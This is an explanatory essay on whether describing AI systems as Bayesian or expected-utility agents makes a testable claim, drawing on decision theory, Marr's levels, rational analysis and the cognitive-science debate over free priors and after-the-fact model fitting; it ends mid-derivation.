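# When calling an AI system a Bayesian or expected-utility agent makes a testable claim

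## Bayesian agents, expected utility and rational analysis: the basic ideas

In statistics and economics, a Bayesian agent is an idealised decision-maker that represents its beliefs as probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives, and chooses the action whose consequences have the highest average value under a utility function. Economists have long described buyers and investors this way, and psychologists have described human memory and perception in the same terms. Researchers now apply these terms to trained AI systems, for example when they ask how confident a chatbot is or what a software agent is trying to achieve. A rational-agent description is an account of this kind, which treats a system as having beliefs and a utility function and as choosing the best action according to both.

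Calling an AI system a Bayesian or expected-utility agent is informative to the extent that the system could have behaved in ways that contradict the description. Critics of Bayesian psychology have complained that often no behavior could contradict it, and the same worry applies to AI. Separating the parts of the description makes this worry easier to assess.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule fixes how a probability should change in the light of evidence. It starts from a prior, which is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis holds. The result is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence:

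posterior = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (overall probability of the evidence)

If one person in 200 has a disease, the prior probability that a person has it is 0.005. Suppose a test flags 99.5 per cent of ill people (its hit rate) and 1 per cent of healthy people (its false-alarm rate). Among 200,000 people, 1,000 are ill, and 995 of them test positive. The other 199,000 are healthy, and 1,990 of them test positive too. The posterior probability that a person who tests positive is ill is therefore 995 out of 2,985, or about 0.33. A patient who tests positive is still probably healthy, even though the test is very accurate, because healthy people outnumber ill ones by 199 to 1.

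The same positive result gives someone with a prior of one in three a posterior of about 0.98. They might have that prior because they have already tested positive once. The posterior from the first test serves as the prior for the second, provided the errors of the two tests are unrelated.

The same test result can therefore support a probability of 0.33 or 0.98, depending only on the prior. This matters when inferring beliefs from behaviour. A doctor who treats every patient who tests positive as almost certainly ill may be forgetting how rare the disease is, or may be reasoning correctly from a prior of one in three. An observer who can choose the doctor's prior after hearing the diagnosis can always make the doctor's reasoning look correct. The prior is then a free parameter, a part of the model that the modeller can set after seeing the data.

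### Expected utility

Beliefs alone do not produce a choice, so the description also needs a utility function. This function assigns numbers to outcomes such that the system prefers options with higher expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of those numbers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella has 5, and staying dry without one has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

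Now change the three numbers to 2, 4 and 8. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. Utilities therefore carry more than a ranking. They also encode how large the gaps between outcomes are, and the gaps show up in behaviour: with the original numbers the walker stops carrying the umbrella once the chance of rain drops below one half, and with the new ones once it drops below two thirds. (The zero point and the size of the unit mean nothing. Doubling every utility, or adding seven to each, leaves all the choices as they were.)

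Where would such numbers come from, for a person or a machine that never wrote any down? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in 1944. Their theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists the four conditions that the preferences must meet:

- Any two lotteries are comparable (completeness).
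- The preferences never run in a circle (transitivity).
- Tiny changes in probability do not cause abrupt reversals (continuity).
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers (independence).

If all four hold, there is a utility function for which ranking the lotteries by expected value matches the agent's preferences. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

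The theorem starts with a pattern of preferences and shows that a utility function can represent it, so that the agent behaves *as if* maximising expected utility. It does not assume that the agent consults such a function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later derived those from preferences as well. Roughly, someone who would rather bet on rain than on snow thinks rain more likely. His derivation requires a strong assumption about which acts are available, including, for every outcome, an act that brings it about no matter what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would require an act yielding total bliss for everyone even in a world where a meteor wipes out the human race.

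Several philosophers have objected that being representable by a probability function and a utility function is different from having them. If the standard theory can represent someone as an expected-utility maximiser, a rival theory can represent the same person as having incoherent beliefs and maximising something else. The representation theorem by itself gives no reason to favour the first description.

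### Levels of explanation

Cognitive scientists have a standard vocabulary for distinguishing between matching a pattern and describing a mechanism, which comes from the neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982). Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. The top level, usually called the computational level, covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because it fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not matter, and returning an item cancels its price. The next level is the procedure, for instance writing numbers in Arabic numerals and carrying from right to left. The bottom level is the hardware. A child using a pencil may follow the same procedure as a register built from transistors, even though the hardware is very different.

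Marr held that the levels constrain each other only loosely. For example, we can know that a device adds without knowing how it adds. A Bayesian or expected-utility model normally belongs to the top level, where it describes the problem and its ideal solution.

### Rational analysis

In *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991), the psychologist John Anderson turned the top level into a research method called rational analysis. It explains behaviour by working out what would be optimal given a task, an environment and stated limits. Its predictions come from the statistics of the environment and require no theory of how the mind is built. Anderson developed the method because he was frustrated with psychologists who picked mechanisms from what he called an "infinite grab bag" and defended them only by their fit to a class of experiments.

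Rational analysis has six steps. In *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, Chater and Oaksford (1999) work through them to explain forgetting in human memory.

1. Specify the goal. Memory should make an item available in proportion to the chance that the person will need it.
2. Model the environment. That chance depends on past use. If a text mentioned Iraq one sentence ago, facts about Iraq will probably be useful in the next sentence; if the last mention was days ago, probably not.
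3. Assume as little as possible about computing limits. Anderson assumed only that people search memories one at a time, at a fixed cost each.
4. Derive the best behaviour. The search should stop when the probability of needing the next item, multiplied by the gain from finding it, falls below the cost of looking.
5. Compare the result with the data. The model implies that recall drops quickly at first and then ever more slowly.
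6. If the prediction fails, revise the assumptions and go round again.

Anderson's analysis includes both parts of the Bayesian agent. He used Bayes' rule to estimate how likely an item was to be needed, based on how long ago the person first met it and how often they had used it since. The stopping rule is a small expected-utility calculation.

In the sixth step, as *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) describes it, the researcher adjusts the account of the goal, the environment and the behaviour until the three fit together. Revising a theory after a failed prediction is ordinary science, but with so many things to adjust, the researcher may reach a fit even if the system is far from optimal.

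One way to check a revision is to measure the environment separately. Anderson and Lael Schooler did this by using words in *New York Times* headlines as a stand-in for the demands that daily life makes on memory, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on rational analysis. The statistics resembled those that the memory model had assumed, so the assumption no longer rested on the forgetting data it was meant to explain. Fleig-Goldstein offers another safeguard, borrowed from astronomy, which is that a revision should improve predictions somewhere other than at the discrepancy that prompted it. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers kept the law of gravity and posited an unseen planet. Their later discovery of Neptune showed that this was more than an excuse for the failed prediction.

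### What a trained model is

A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers, which an automated procedure repeatedly adjusts to improve the program's score on a training objective. For a language model, the first objective is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in existing text. Developers then train the model further, as Levine describes, to follow instructions, satisfy human preferences, show a certain character and solve mathematical and coding problems.

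People write an AI system's training objective, so they know what it is. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) treats the objective as a good place to start an analysis at Marr's top level, and gives an example where this was useful. A system that learned by predicting text should do better when the right answer is a common string than when it is a rare one, even on tasks where frequency is irrelevant. GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, behaved that way. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

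That is a real prediction from a known objective, but knowing the objective is not the same as knowing the model's goals. A warehouse robot might earn reward in training for carrying parcels to the loading bay, in warehouses where the bay always has a red door. A robot that aims for the bay will score well, but so will one that aims for red doors, or one that has learned steering habits and has nothing worth calling a goal. The objective ranks behaviour only in the training warehouses. Levine argues more generally that a system trained to maximise a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal once deployed, especially where conditions differ from those in training.

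*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that Marr's levels apply easily to the learning process, where the reward defines the problem and the training algorithm is the procedure for solving it. The levels are harder to apply to the finished network. Unless someone has interpreted its internal activity, the only procedure we can identify is the raw arithmetic that turns inputs into outputs.

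### Three things the claim can mean

Someone who calls a trained model an expected-utility agent may be making any of three claims, and different evidence counts against each.

The weakest claim is an as-if description of past behaviour. It says that the recorded choices look like those of an expected-utility maximiser, and commits the speaker to nothing about the system's machinery or future behaviour. The record counts against this claim if the system strictly preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, because no assignment of numbers to A, B and C fits those choices as long as the three outcomes stay the same throughout. Sometimes they don't. A holidaymaker can consistently prefer a bathing suit to a tennis racquet on Monday and the racquet to the bathing suit on Tuesday if Monday's trip is to the beach and Tuesday's is to the tennis courts, since "bathing suit at the beach" and "bathing suit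 at the courts" are sensibly counted as separate outcomes. But if the describer may split outcomes again after every awkward choice, there is a simple proof that some utility function fits any behaviour at all. The description therefore excludes something only if the describer settles the individuation of outcomes, the rule for when two outcomes count as the same, beforehand.

Calling a system an expected-utility agent can also be a stronger claim, one that predicts new behaviour. Suppose the walker has always switched to taking the umbrella at an even chance of rain. If staying dry without the umbrella is worth 10 and getting wet is worth 0, carrying it is worth 5. Now rain is certain, but a covered route that keeps the walker dry is open seven days in ten. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the walker should leave it. If the walker takes it anyway, the prediction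 has failed. The describer could say that the walker must have doubted the route would be open, and that may be true, but a belief added after the choice is a free parameter used to save the description. The prediction has content to the extent that beliefs and utilities stay fixed between the old setting and the new one. If the system's choices are noisy, the describer also has to state in advance how many misses would count as failure. For the robot, a good test would be to paint the bay door blue and put a red door somewhere else.

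The third claim is that the system has internal representations of how likely the outcomes are and of how good they are, and combines the two to choose. Predicting the system's behaviour well does not establish this. A walker who follows the rule "carry an umbrella when the forecast is above 50 per cent" makes the same choice as an expected-utility maximiser on every ordinary morning, without multiplying probabilities by utilities. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, say that infinitely many mechanisms could generate any given behaviour. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the related point that behaviour may agree with a formal theory of thought because the theory captures the problem correctly, while a very different kind of mechanism approximates the solution.

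Evidence against a claim about process can come from inside the system. If researchers alter the activity that supposedly encodes the chance of rain and the choice does not change, then the system was not using that activity to make the choice. Behaviour can also provide evidence, particularly mistakes, because different procedures tend to fail in different ways under difficult conditions. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio gave up their first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes largely because of experiments on human perception, but kept their theory of what problem the matching solves.

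A system that computes expected utilities but makes arithmetic errors will sometimes choose in circles, picking A over B, B over C and C over A, so the as-if summary can be false even when the claim about process is roughly true. For someone worried about how an AI system will behave in untested situations, the prediction matters most. Evidence about the process becomes important when the new situation is so unlike the old ones that past predictive success is little guide.

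## The dispute over free priors and after-the-fact explanations in cognitive science

Psychologists have already argued at length about whether Bayesian models of the human mind rule anything out. The argument peaked in the early 2010s, when such models were spreading quickly. A search for "Bayesian" in the journal *Psychological Review* found 51 articles, 35 of them from 2005 or later. Researchers were reporting that people come close to the Bayesian optimum in tasks as different as pointing at a target and guessing how long a politician will stay in office.

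### The case against the models

The psychologists Bowers and Davis, in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012), and in the longer article that it defends, argued that these results were much weaker evidence than they looked. Their argument has three premises:

- A modeller can alter the prior, the likelihood or the utility function after seeing the results, and can fit almost any results by doing so.
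- Modellers have often done this.
- They have rarely checked whether a non-Bayesian model fits the same results equally well.

If all this is true, a Bayesian model's good fit to people's behaviour is poor evidence that their minds do anything like Bayesian inference. It is also poor evidence that people perform well, because the modeller has adjusted the standard of good performance to match what they do.

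Flexibility alone would be a weak objection, since many respectable theories have adjustable parts. The critics' case depends mostly on their claim about what modellers did, so the examples matter.

### A prior for slow motion

Moving objects tend to look slower when they stand out less from their background. In 2002 Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson proposed a Bayesian explanation and linked it to drivers' habit of speeding up in fog. They assumed that a faint image gives a less reliable measurement of speed, and that the visual system has a prior favouring slow movement. When the measurement is less reliable, the prior has more influence and the estimated speed drops.

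Some invented numbers make the mechanism clearer. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5, and the eye measures a speed of 10 with a standard error of 2.5. Bayes' rule gives an average of the two, weighted by how precise each is:

estimate = 10 × 5² ÷ (5² + 2.5²) = 8

If fog doubles the error to 5, the estimate falls to 10 × 25 ÷ 50 = 5. The object looks much slower, although its speed has not changed.

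Weiss and his colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the slow prior, either from first principles or from measurement. They also added a function that converted the physical contrast of the image into perceived contrast. According to Bowers and Davis, the only justification for this function was that it improved the fit.

In 2006, Peter Thompson and two colleagues reported that low contrast makes slow movement look slower but often makes fast movement look faster. A prior centred on zero cannot produce the second effect, because it always pulls the estimate down. Alan Stocker and Simoncelli, whose own data showed no such reversal, replied that their version of the model could accommodate one if the prior rose at high speeds.

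This is the critics' best example. In the model, a faint image shifts the estimate towards speeds that the prior makes more probable. People will therefore underestimate speed if the prior falls as speed increases, overestimate it if the prior rises, and underestimate lower speeds but overestimate higher ones if the prior falls and then rises. A modeller free to choose the prior can pick its shape to match the errors, whichever way they go. The model still rules out a few results, such as a little more blur reversing the direction of the error at a given speed. But the explanation was appealing because it said that things look slow because most things in the world are slow. A rising prior needs a different explanation, in which very fast movement is more common than fairly fast movement.

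That is at least a testable claim about the world, and an analysis of films and videos does support the idea that slow movement is the most common kind. Experimenters have also shifted the prior by training people on displays that moved fast more often than slowly. Faint, slow-moving displays gradually came to look faster to them. Both findings favour some version of the Bayesian account, though neither explains why people without the training overestimate the speed of faint, fast motion.

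Hassan and Hammett (2015), in *Perceptual biases are inconsistent with Bayesian encoding of speed*, made the kind of comparison that the critics had found missing. They preferred a rival to the Bayesian account, in which the visual system computes speed from the ratio of two signals. They reported that this rival explains both the effect of contrast and the biases that arise when the brightness changes or the eye has adapted to earlier motion.

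### Card choices and penalty kicks

A second example is a reasoning task devised by Peter Wason. People see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, and say which they would turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. Only the A and the 7 can reveal a violation, but people often pick the 2 and rarely pick the 7. Psychologists took this as a textbook case of bad reasoning until 1994, when Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that the choices were close to optimal. On their account, people are trying to find out whether A and 2 tend to go together at all, and they assume that both are rare.

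Whether the 2 or the 7 is the better card to turn over depends on how common the symbols are assumed to be. Suppose that one card in ten has an A and one in ten has a 2. If the two always go together, there is certainly an A behind the 2. If they are unrelated, the chance is only one in ten, so turning the 2 over is very informative. Turning the 7 over is much less informative, because it will probably have no A behind it either way. Now suppose that A and 2 each appear on eight cards in ten. An A behind the 2 would be likely even if the two were unrelated, but the absence of an A behind the 7 would be surprising unless the rule held, so the 7 becomes the better choice.

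So the model depends on the rarity assumption, which Bowers and Davis gave two reasons to doubt. First, the A and the 2 are not rare among the four cards on the table. Second, Walter Schroyens and Walter Schaeken pooled 65 experiments on a closely related task, in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from an "if" statement, and found that the model fitted only if the probabilities were fairly high.

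Oaksford and Chater answered that people may reasonably bring different assumptions to the two tasks, because the card task presents the rule as a conjecture to test and the other task presents it as something the speaker asserts. That is plausible, and an experiment could test it by presenting the same cards with the rule first as a conjecture and then as an assertion, to see whether the choices change. Their other defence was that the failed prediction counted only against the assumption that people's mental procedures have no effects of their own. This is more worrying, because if a modeller can attribute every failure to the procedure and every success to the Bayesian analysis, it is hard to see what result could count against the analysis.

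Researchers can also explain an awkward result by changing the utility function. Goalkeepers facing a penalty save more shots when they wait to see where the ball goes, but they nearly always dive early. Kickers score most often by aiming at the upper corners, yet usually shoot low. In 2009 Michael Bar-Eli and two colleagues proposed that both are acting optimally because they care about more than goals. They suggested that a goalkeeper feels worse about conceding a goal while standing still than after diving, and that a kicker feels worse about missing the net than about a save.

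Goalkeepers may well dive early because they mind looking passive, and Bowers and Davis called this explanation reasonable. But they objected that if goalkeepers had waited and kickers had aimed high, the players would also have counted as optimal, under a utility function that includes only goals. To turn the explanation into a prediction, a researcher would have to measure how much players mind looking passive, and then predict which of them dive early.

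### Untested rivals

Many Bayesian models may also predict behaviour correctly without describing the process behind it, because a simpler process would produce the same behaviour. In a guessing game with a deck in which 70 per cent of the cards are marked A and the rest B, the best strategy is to guess A every time, which is right 70 per cent of the time. People tend to guess A on about 70 per cent of turns instead. This is called probability matching, and it is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time.

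Some Bayesian modellers explained probability matching by supposing that people expect the sequence to contain a pattern and look for it. But when Derek Koehler and Greta James changed the task so that no pattern could help, people still matched. Bowers and Davis proposed a simple neural network that matches probabilities without any added assumption about patterns. It behaves roughly like someone who repeats a guess until it fails and then switches.

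Griffiths, Chater and two colleagues, who build such models, replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (2012) that people often match something more complicated than the frequency of rewards. In several experiments, the spread of people's answers resembles the posterior distribution of a Bayesian model, as if each person had drawn one answer at random from it. Drawing a single sample makes sense when being right brings little benefit and further samples take time or effort. This account predicts that people will choose the best option more often when being right matters more. The researchers added that a procedure based on repeating successes and switching after failures can produce samples from the posterior, so the network and the Bayesian model might be compatible.

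That reply is a good one, but if so many simple procedures approximate Bayesian inference, a good Bayesian fit is little evidence of which of them people use. Griffiths and colleagues readily accepted this. They compared a Bayesian model to the theory of aerodynamics, which helps explain how birds fly without describing muscle or bone. A physicist's model of flight and a biologist's model of the wing can both be correct, so there may be no point in choosing between them.

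That defence does not help anyone who claims that the mind itself performs Bayesian calculations, because that claim requires comparisons with rival models. Griffiths and colleagues listed studies that had made such comparisons, including one on visual search that tested Bayesian models against seven alternatives. Bowers and Davis replied that they had said such comparisons were made "rarely", not "never", and that some of the rivals in these studies were straw men.

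### "Bayesian Fundamentalism"

A year earlier, Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, had criticised much of the same literature for ignoring how the mind works. They called the attempt to explain behaviour from rational principles, without reference to psychological or neural processes, "Bayesian Fundamentalism". They compared it to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by stimuli and rewards and refused to theorise about mental processes.

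Bayesian models can resemble behaviourism, even though they attribute beliefs to people and behaviourists avoided talking about beliefs. A modeller may choose those beliefs to connect an environment with a response, without any evidence of what happens inside the head. We then learn little more about a person's mind from the model than from a behaviourist account.

Jones and Love also complained that modellers generally assume what the environment is like without measuring it. They argued that Bayes' rule itself is conceptually trivial, and that the important assumptions are in the hypotheses the modeller allows the person to consider and the shortcuts used to calculate the answer. Modellers often leave it unclear which of these assumptions are supposed to be facts about the mind. Jones and Love proposed developing Bayesian models together with theories of how people represent and process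 information.

In *The imaginary fundamentalists* (2011), Chater, Goodman and colleagues conceded that these criticisms would be a necessary corrective if there were any Bayesian Fundamentalists, but denied that there were. They said that Bayesian researchers care a great deal about algorithms and brains, attend to the structure of the environment, and compare models rigorously.

The denial is slightly overstated. As Bowers and Davis noted, Anderson had set out to predict behaviour from the environment rather than the mind, although he also called computing limits the Achilles heel of the enterprise. But by 2011 several researchers were working on procedures that could approximate Bayesian inference. The exchange mostly showed that hardly anyone wanted to defend the position Jones and Love had described.

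### Choosing the task and the model

Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, took published models and tried them on slightly different tasks or with slightly different assumptions. (This is Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, and not the psychologist Colin Davis who wrote with Bowers.)

One of the models came from an experiment in which people looked at towers of blocks on a screen and judged whether they would fall. Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum found that the answers closely fitted a model of someone who understands Newtonian physics but sees the blocks' positions imperfectly. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to a task involving the same physics, in which people judge which way a balance beam with weights on it will tip. For a wide range of arrangements, the model predicted that people would always answer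 correctly, given any reasonable amount of visual error. But children and many adults make systematic mistakes, such as counting the weights and ignoring their distance from the pivot.

This shows that "people reason about physics like Newtonians with blurry vision" is much too broad a conclusion to draw from the tower result, though it doesn't make the result itself wrong. Marcus and Davis suspected that the whole literature had this problem, with researchers moving on to new subjects after one success. In memory research, for example, a rational analysis fits the rate of forgetting well but not the unreliability of eyewitnesses. Marcus and Davis recommended studying one subject in depth, including the tasks that people do badly.

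The other problem they raised was the choice of model, which they illustrated with an experiment on communication by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman. Listeners saw a blue circle, a second blue object of another shape, and a third object that was neither blue nor a circle, and bet on which one a speaker meant by "blue". Frank and Goodman's model predicted the bets almost perfectly. It assumed that listeners expect speakers to choose each word in proportion to how specific it is. "Circle" applies to one object and "blue" to two, so listeners would expect someone referring to the blue circle to say "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third.

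An ideal speaker would surely say "circle" every time. When Marcus and Davis gave the model that rule, which maximises expected utility, the fit became much worse. Frank and Goodman had described speakers as acting rationally, but their model fitted because it assumed a suboptimal decision rule.

One reasonable defence of the proportional rule is that psychologists have used rules like it since Duncan Luce's work on choice in 1959, well before anyone needed one to make a Bayesian model fit the data. But Marcus and Davis showed that the decision rule varies from study to study. Among four prominent studies, two assumed that people pick the most probable answer, one used the proportional rule, and one took the median of the posterior distribution. Some of this variation is justified, since a median makes sense for a numerical answer but not for a choice between two words. Even so, a modeller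 who picks the decision rule after seeing the data has another free parameter besides the prior and the utility function.

The most drastic way to save a model is to decide that people were answering a different question. People think that the sequence of coin tosses THTHTHHT is more likely than eight tails in a row, although for a fair coin the two are equally likely. Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths suggested that people are really judging which sequence is better evidence of a fair coin, which would make their answer correct. Marcus and Davis pointed out that even if this is so, people have misunderstood a plain question, so they are still making an error, but in comprehension rather than reasoning. They thought that such explanations should be rare and have independent support.

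### Frameworks and models

Defenders answered the charge of unfalsifiability mainly by distinguishing frameworks from models. A framework is a general perspective with tools for building models, and a model makes specific assumptions to account for a specific phenomenon. The claim that people's judgements reflect Bayesian inference belongs to the framework, while the claim that people judge speed with a particular prior and a particular amount of visual error is a model. Griffiths and colleagues argued that experiments can refute the model but typically cannot refute the framework, and that the same is true of quantum mechanics, the germ theory of disease and the theory of evolution. Scientists judge a framework by whether it keeps producing models that make successful new predictions, or only models that need constant patching.

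Other frameworks for modeling the mind also have free parameters. Someone who models it as a neural network chooses the architecture, the learning procedure, the starting state and the training examples. Someone who uses a system of symbolic rules can write as many rules as they like. Griffiths and colleagues suggested that Bayesian models attract the complaint because Bayesian modelers have to state their assumptions, while the equivalent assumptions in other models stay hidden.

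They gave the example of word recognition. People recognise common words faster than rare ones, and the time depends roughly on the logarithm of a word's frequency. Several network models had this logarithm built in only because it fits the data. In Dennis Norris's Bayesian model, the effect follows from using a word's frequency as its prior probability, which anyone can estimate by counting words.

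The same model also illustrates the critics' worry. People are quicker to recognise words they learned early in life, even after allowing for word frequency, and Norris suggested that this too could go into the prior, which would then no longer come from word counts alone. Later versions also changed the likelihood. The original could not explain why a brief glimpse of "talbe" helps people recognise "TABLE", so Norris and a colleague borrowed a different scheme for coding letter positions. Bowers and Davis objected to Norris's claim that the original model's behaviour follows entirely from the requirement to make optimal decisions, not to these changes as modelling.

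The two sides disagreed less about free parameters than it seemed. Bowers and Davis said they had never argued that Bayesian models had more free parameters than other models, and had stressed the issue only because modellers so often claimed to have fewer. They also agreed that the right question about the framework was whether it was productive.

The distinction between the Bayesian framework and specific Bayesian models answers the charge that the whole approach is unscientific, but it also weakens the defenders' case. If no experiment can refute the framework, no single successful model can confirm it, and calling a mind "Bayesian" without specifying a prior, a likelihood and a decision rule predicts no particular behavior.

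The two sides also disagreed about what the models are for. Griffiths and colleagues wrote that modellers seldom aim to show that people are optimal, and instead use the optimal solution to explain *why* people behave as they do. If behaviour matches the best solution to a problem, people may behave that way because it is the best solution. Bowers and Davis did not think this described the literature they had read, which included an article by Weiss and colleagues titled "Motion illusions as optimal percepts". They also doubted the explanations, because a different prior and likelihood might fit the behaviour equally well and suggest a different reason for it.

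### A test with measured priors

In a 2006 study, Griffiths and Tenenbaum seemed to avoid the problem of free priors by taking their priors from records of actual life spans, poems and box-office takings. They asked students to predict everyday quantities from a single number, such as how long a man will live if he is now 18, how long a poem is if a friend's favourite line is line 5, or how much a film will take in total if it has taken 10 million dollars so far. Each group of students saw a different number; for the life span question, the man's age was 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96.

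For every question, the model treated the number given as equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the total. Suppose that a third of poems have 10 lines, a third have 20 and a third have 40. If the favourite line is line 5, the chance of hearing that number is 1/10 for the shortest poems, 1/20 for the middle ones and 1/40 for the longest, so the posterior probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The model predicts the median of this distribution, which is 10 lines. If the favourite line is line 12, the poem cannot have 10 lines, so the prediction rises to 20.

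By Marcus and Davis's count, the model accounted very accurately for the answers to seven of the nine questions. It could easily have failed if, for example, the students had doubled every number, but they did not predict that a man of 83 will live to 166. Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that people's everyday judgements follow optimal statistical principles and that their expectations closely match the real world.

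Critics replied that the students might have used something simpler. Michael Mozer and two colleagues fitted the data just as well with a model in which each answer draws on only two remembered cases. Stephan Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Michael Kalish then ran new experiments in which the Bayesian model did better. Bowers and Davis remained unpersuaded and suggested that for life spans students could answer "about 75", adding a few years if the man was already older. That rule would work for life spans, but every other quantity would need its own, whereas the Bayesian model used one procedure for all of them. Mozer's model is the more serious competitor. If two memories are enough, the answers are not evidence that individual students have a detailed and accurate prior, even if the group's answers look as though they do.

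Marcus and Davis found a different weakness, in the likelihood, which is the probability of hearing a given number if the total is known. The prior had been measured, but the modeller still had to assume the likelihood, and for two of the questions the assumption was wrong. (Marcus and Davis describe this as a problem with priors, but it concerns the likelihood.) People do not choose their favourite lines evenly from all parts of a poem. In an online collection of favourite passages, the choices were generally first or last lines, with last lines about twice as common as first. In the invented example, if people choose evenly, a favourite line 20 makes it two-thirds probable that the poem has 20 lines and not 40, but if they chose only first and last lines, it would be certain.

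Films have the same problem, because they earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* earned 158 million dollars in its first three days and 533 million in all, so nobody ever heard a running total of 10 million. If the film in the question is now showing, it has probably already earned most of its final total. On that assumption, students overestimated the final total, and their answers were not optimal.

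The graphs also made the model look more accurate than it was, because they plotted the total length of the poem. A poem whose 67th line is someone's favourite must have at least 67 lines under any theory. When Marcus and Davis plotted only the number of lines remaining, the model had some predictive value, but the answers clearly differed from its predictions. For one question, about waiting times, Griffiths and Tenenbaum had tuned the prior to fit the students' responses instead of taking it from records.

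The study is still better evidence than most of what Bowers and Davis criticised. Its priors came mainly from outside the experiment, so critics could find particular faults by checking the remaining assumptions against real-world records. Even with the corrections, students who ignore how films earn money might be reasoning badly, or they might be applying Bayes' rule correctly to mistaken beliefs about films. To find out which, researchers would also have to measure what the students believed, because the records only show what a well-informed person would believe.

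### What both sides accept

Bayesian modelling survived the dispute, but the old question of when a modeller may revise an assumption remains open. The safeguard that Fleig-Goldstein borrowed from astronomy in 2026 would be a fair test of the speed prior. A prior that rises at high speeds would be acceptable if it also predicted errors in another task with fast, faint objects, but not if it fitted only the overestimates that prompted it.

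Both sides accept that some Bayesian models can be refuted. Bowers and Davis asked modellers to derive priors and likelihoods from the problem, the environment and known biological limits, without regard to the data they hoped to explain. Griffiths and colleagues agreed that anyone who claims people are optimal needs strong constraints of this kind, and argued that specific models are as open to refutation as any other empirical hypothesis.

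Two pointing experiments show such a refutation. In 2003 Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy asked people to touch a green area on a screen while avoiding red areas that partly overlapped it. The experimenters set the rewards and penalties, and they matched the variability of the model's movements to that of the participants. That left little in the model to adjust, and in most cases people did as well as the model, which aimed at the point with the highest expected gain. But in those layouts the best point always lay on an obvious line of symmetry. When the same three researchers and Shih-Wei Wu used more complicated layouts in 2006, with the best point far from any such line, people's performance fell sharply and the model no longer described it.

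## Why some prior and some utility function fit any behaviour

The data could have contradicted the model of pointing because the experimenters set its rewards and measured its errors before they compared it with people. Without such constraints, one can always find a utility function or a prior that makes the behaviour optimal. The proofs are short enough to give in full.

### A utility function for any history

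A robot with a left button and a right button presses left, right, left and then stops. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to that sequence and 0 to the other seven possible sequences of three presses. The robot has obtained the highest possible utility, so it qualifies as an expected-utility maximiser.

Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, used a general version of this construction in an essay of 2018. Call everything a system has observed and done so far its history, and suppose we know what the system would do after every possible history. Give a complete history utility 1 if every action in it is the one the system would take at that point, and 0 if any action differs. Whatever the environment does, even if it behaves randomly, the system ends up with a history worth 1. Its expected utility is therefore 1, and nothing can beat that. (A system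 that acts at random needs a different function, which gives every history the same value. No action is then worse than any other.)

Shah's version awarded one point for the right action at each step, which works if the system never stops running. It fails for a system that switches itself off at the first of ten steps. That system earns one point, but by staying on it could have given up the first point and earned the other nine. Assigning value to the complete history instead of to each step avoids this problem.

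People in this debate call an agent "coherent" if its preferences satisfy conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

Nobody can use the all-or-nothing function to predict a system's behaviour, because writing it down requires already knowing that behaviour. Ordinarily, a utility function summarises many choices in a few numbers. There are 45 ways to pair up ten outcomes, and infinitely many lotteries over them, but if an agent's preferences meet the four conditions, ten numbers are enough to reproduce every choice. The all-or-nothing function provides no such summary, because it only lists the system's actions in another notation.

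### A prior for any reported probability

Beliefs allow the same trick. In the earlier medical example, a positive result is 99.5 times as likely if the patient is ill as if the patient is healthy. Suppose a doctor sees a positive result and reports a probability *r* that the patient is ill. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of illness by 99.5, so we can recover the prior by dividing the reported odds by 99.5:

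prior odds = [r ÷ (1 − r)] ÷ 99.5

Turning the odds back into a probability gives:

prior = r ÷ [r + 99.5 × (1 − r)]

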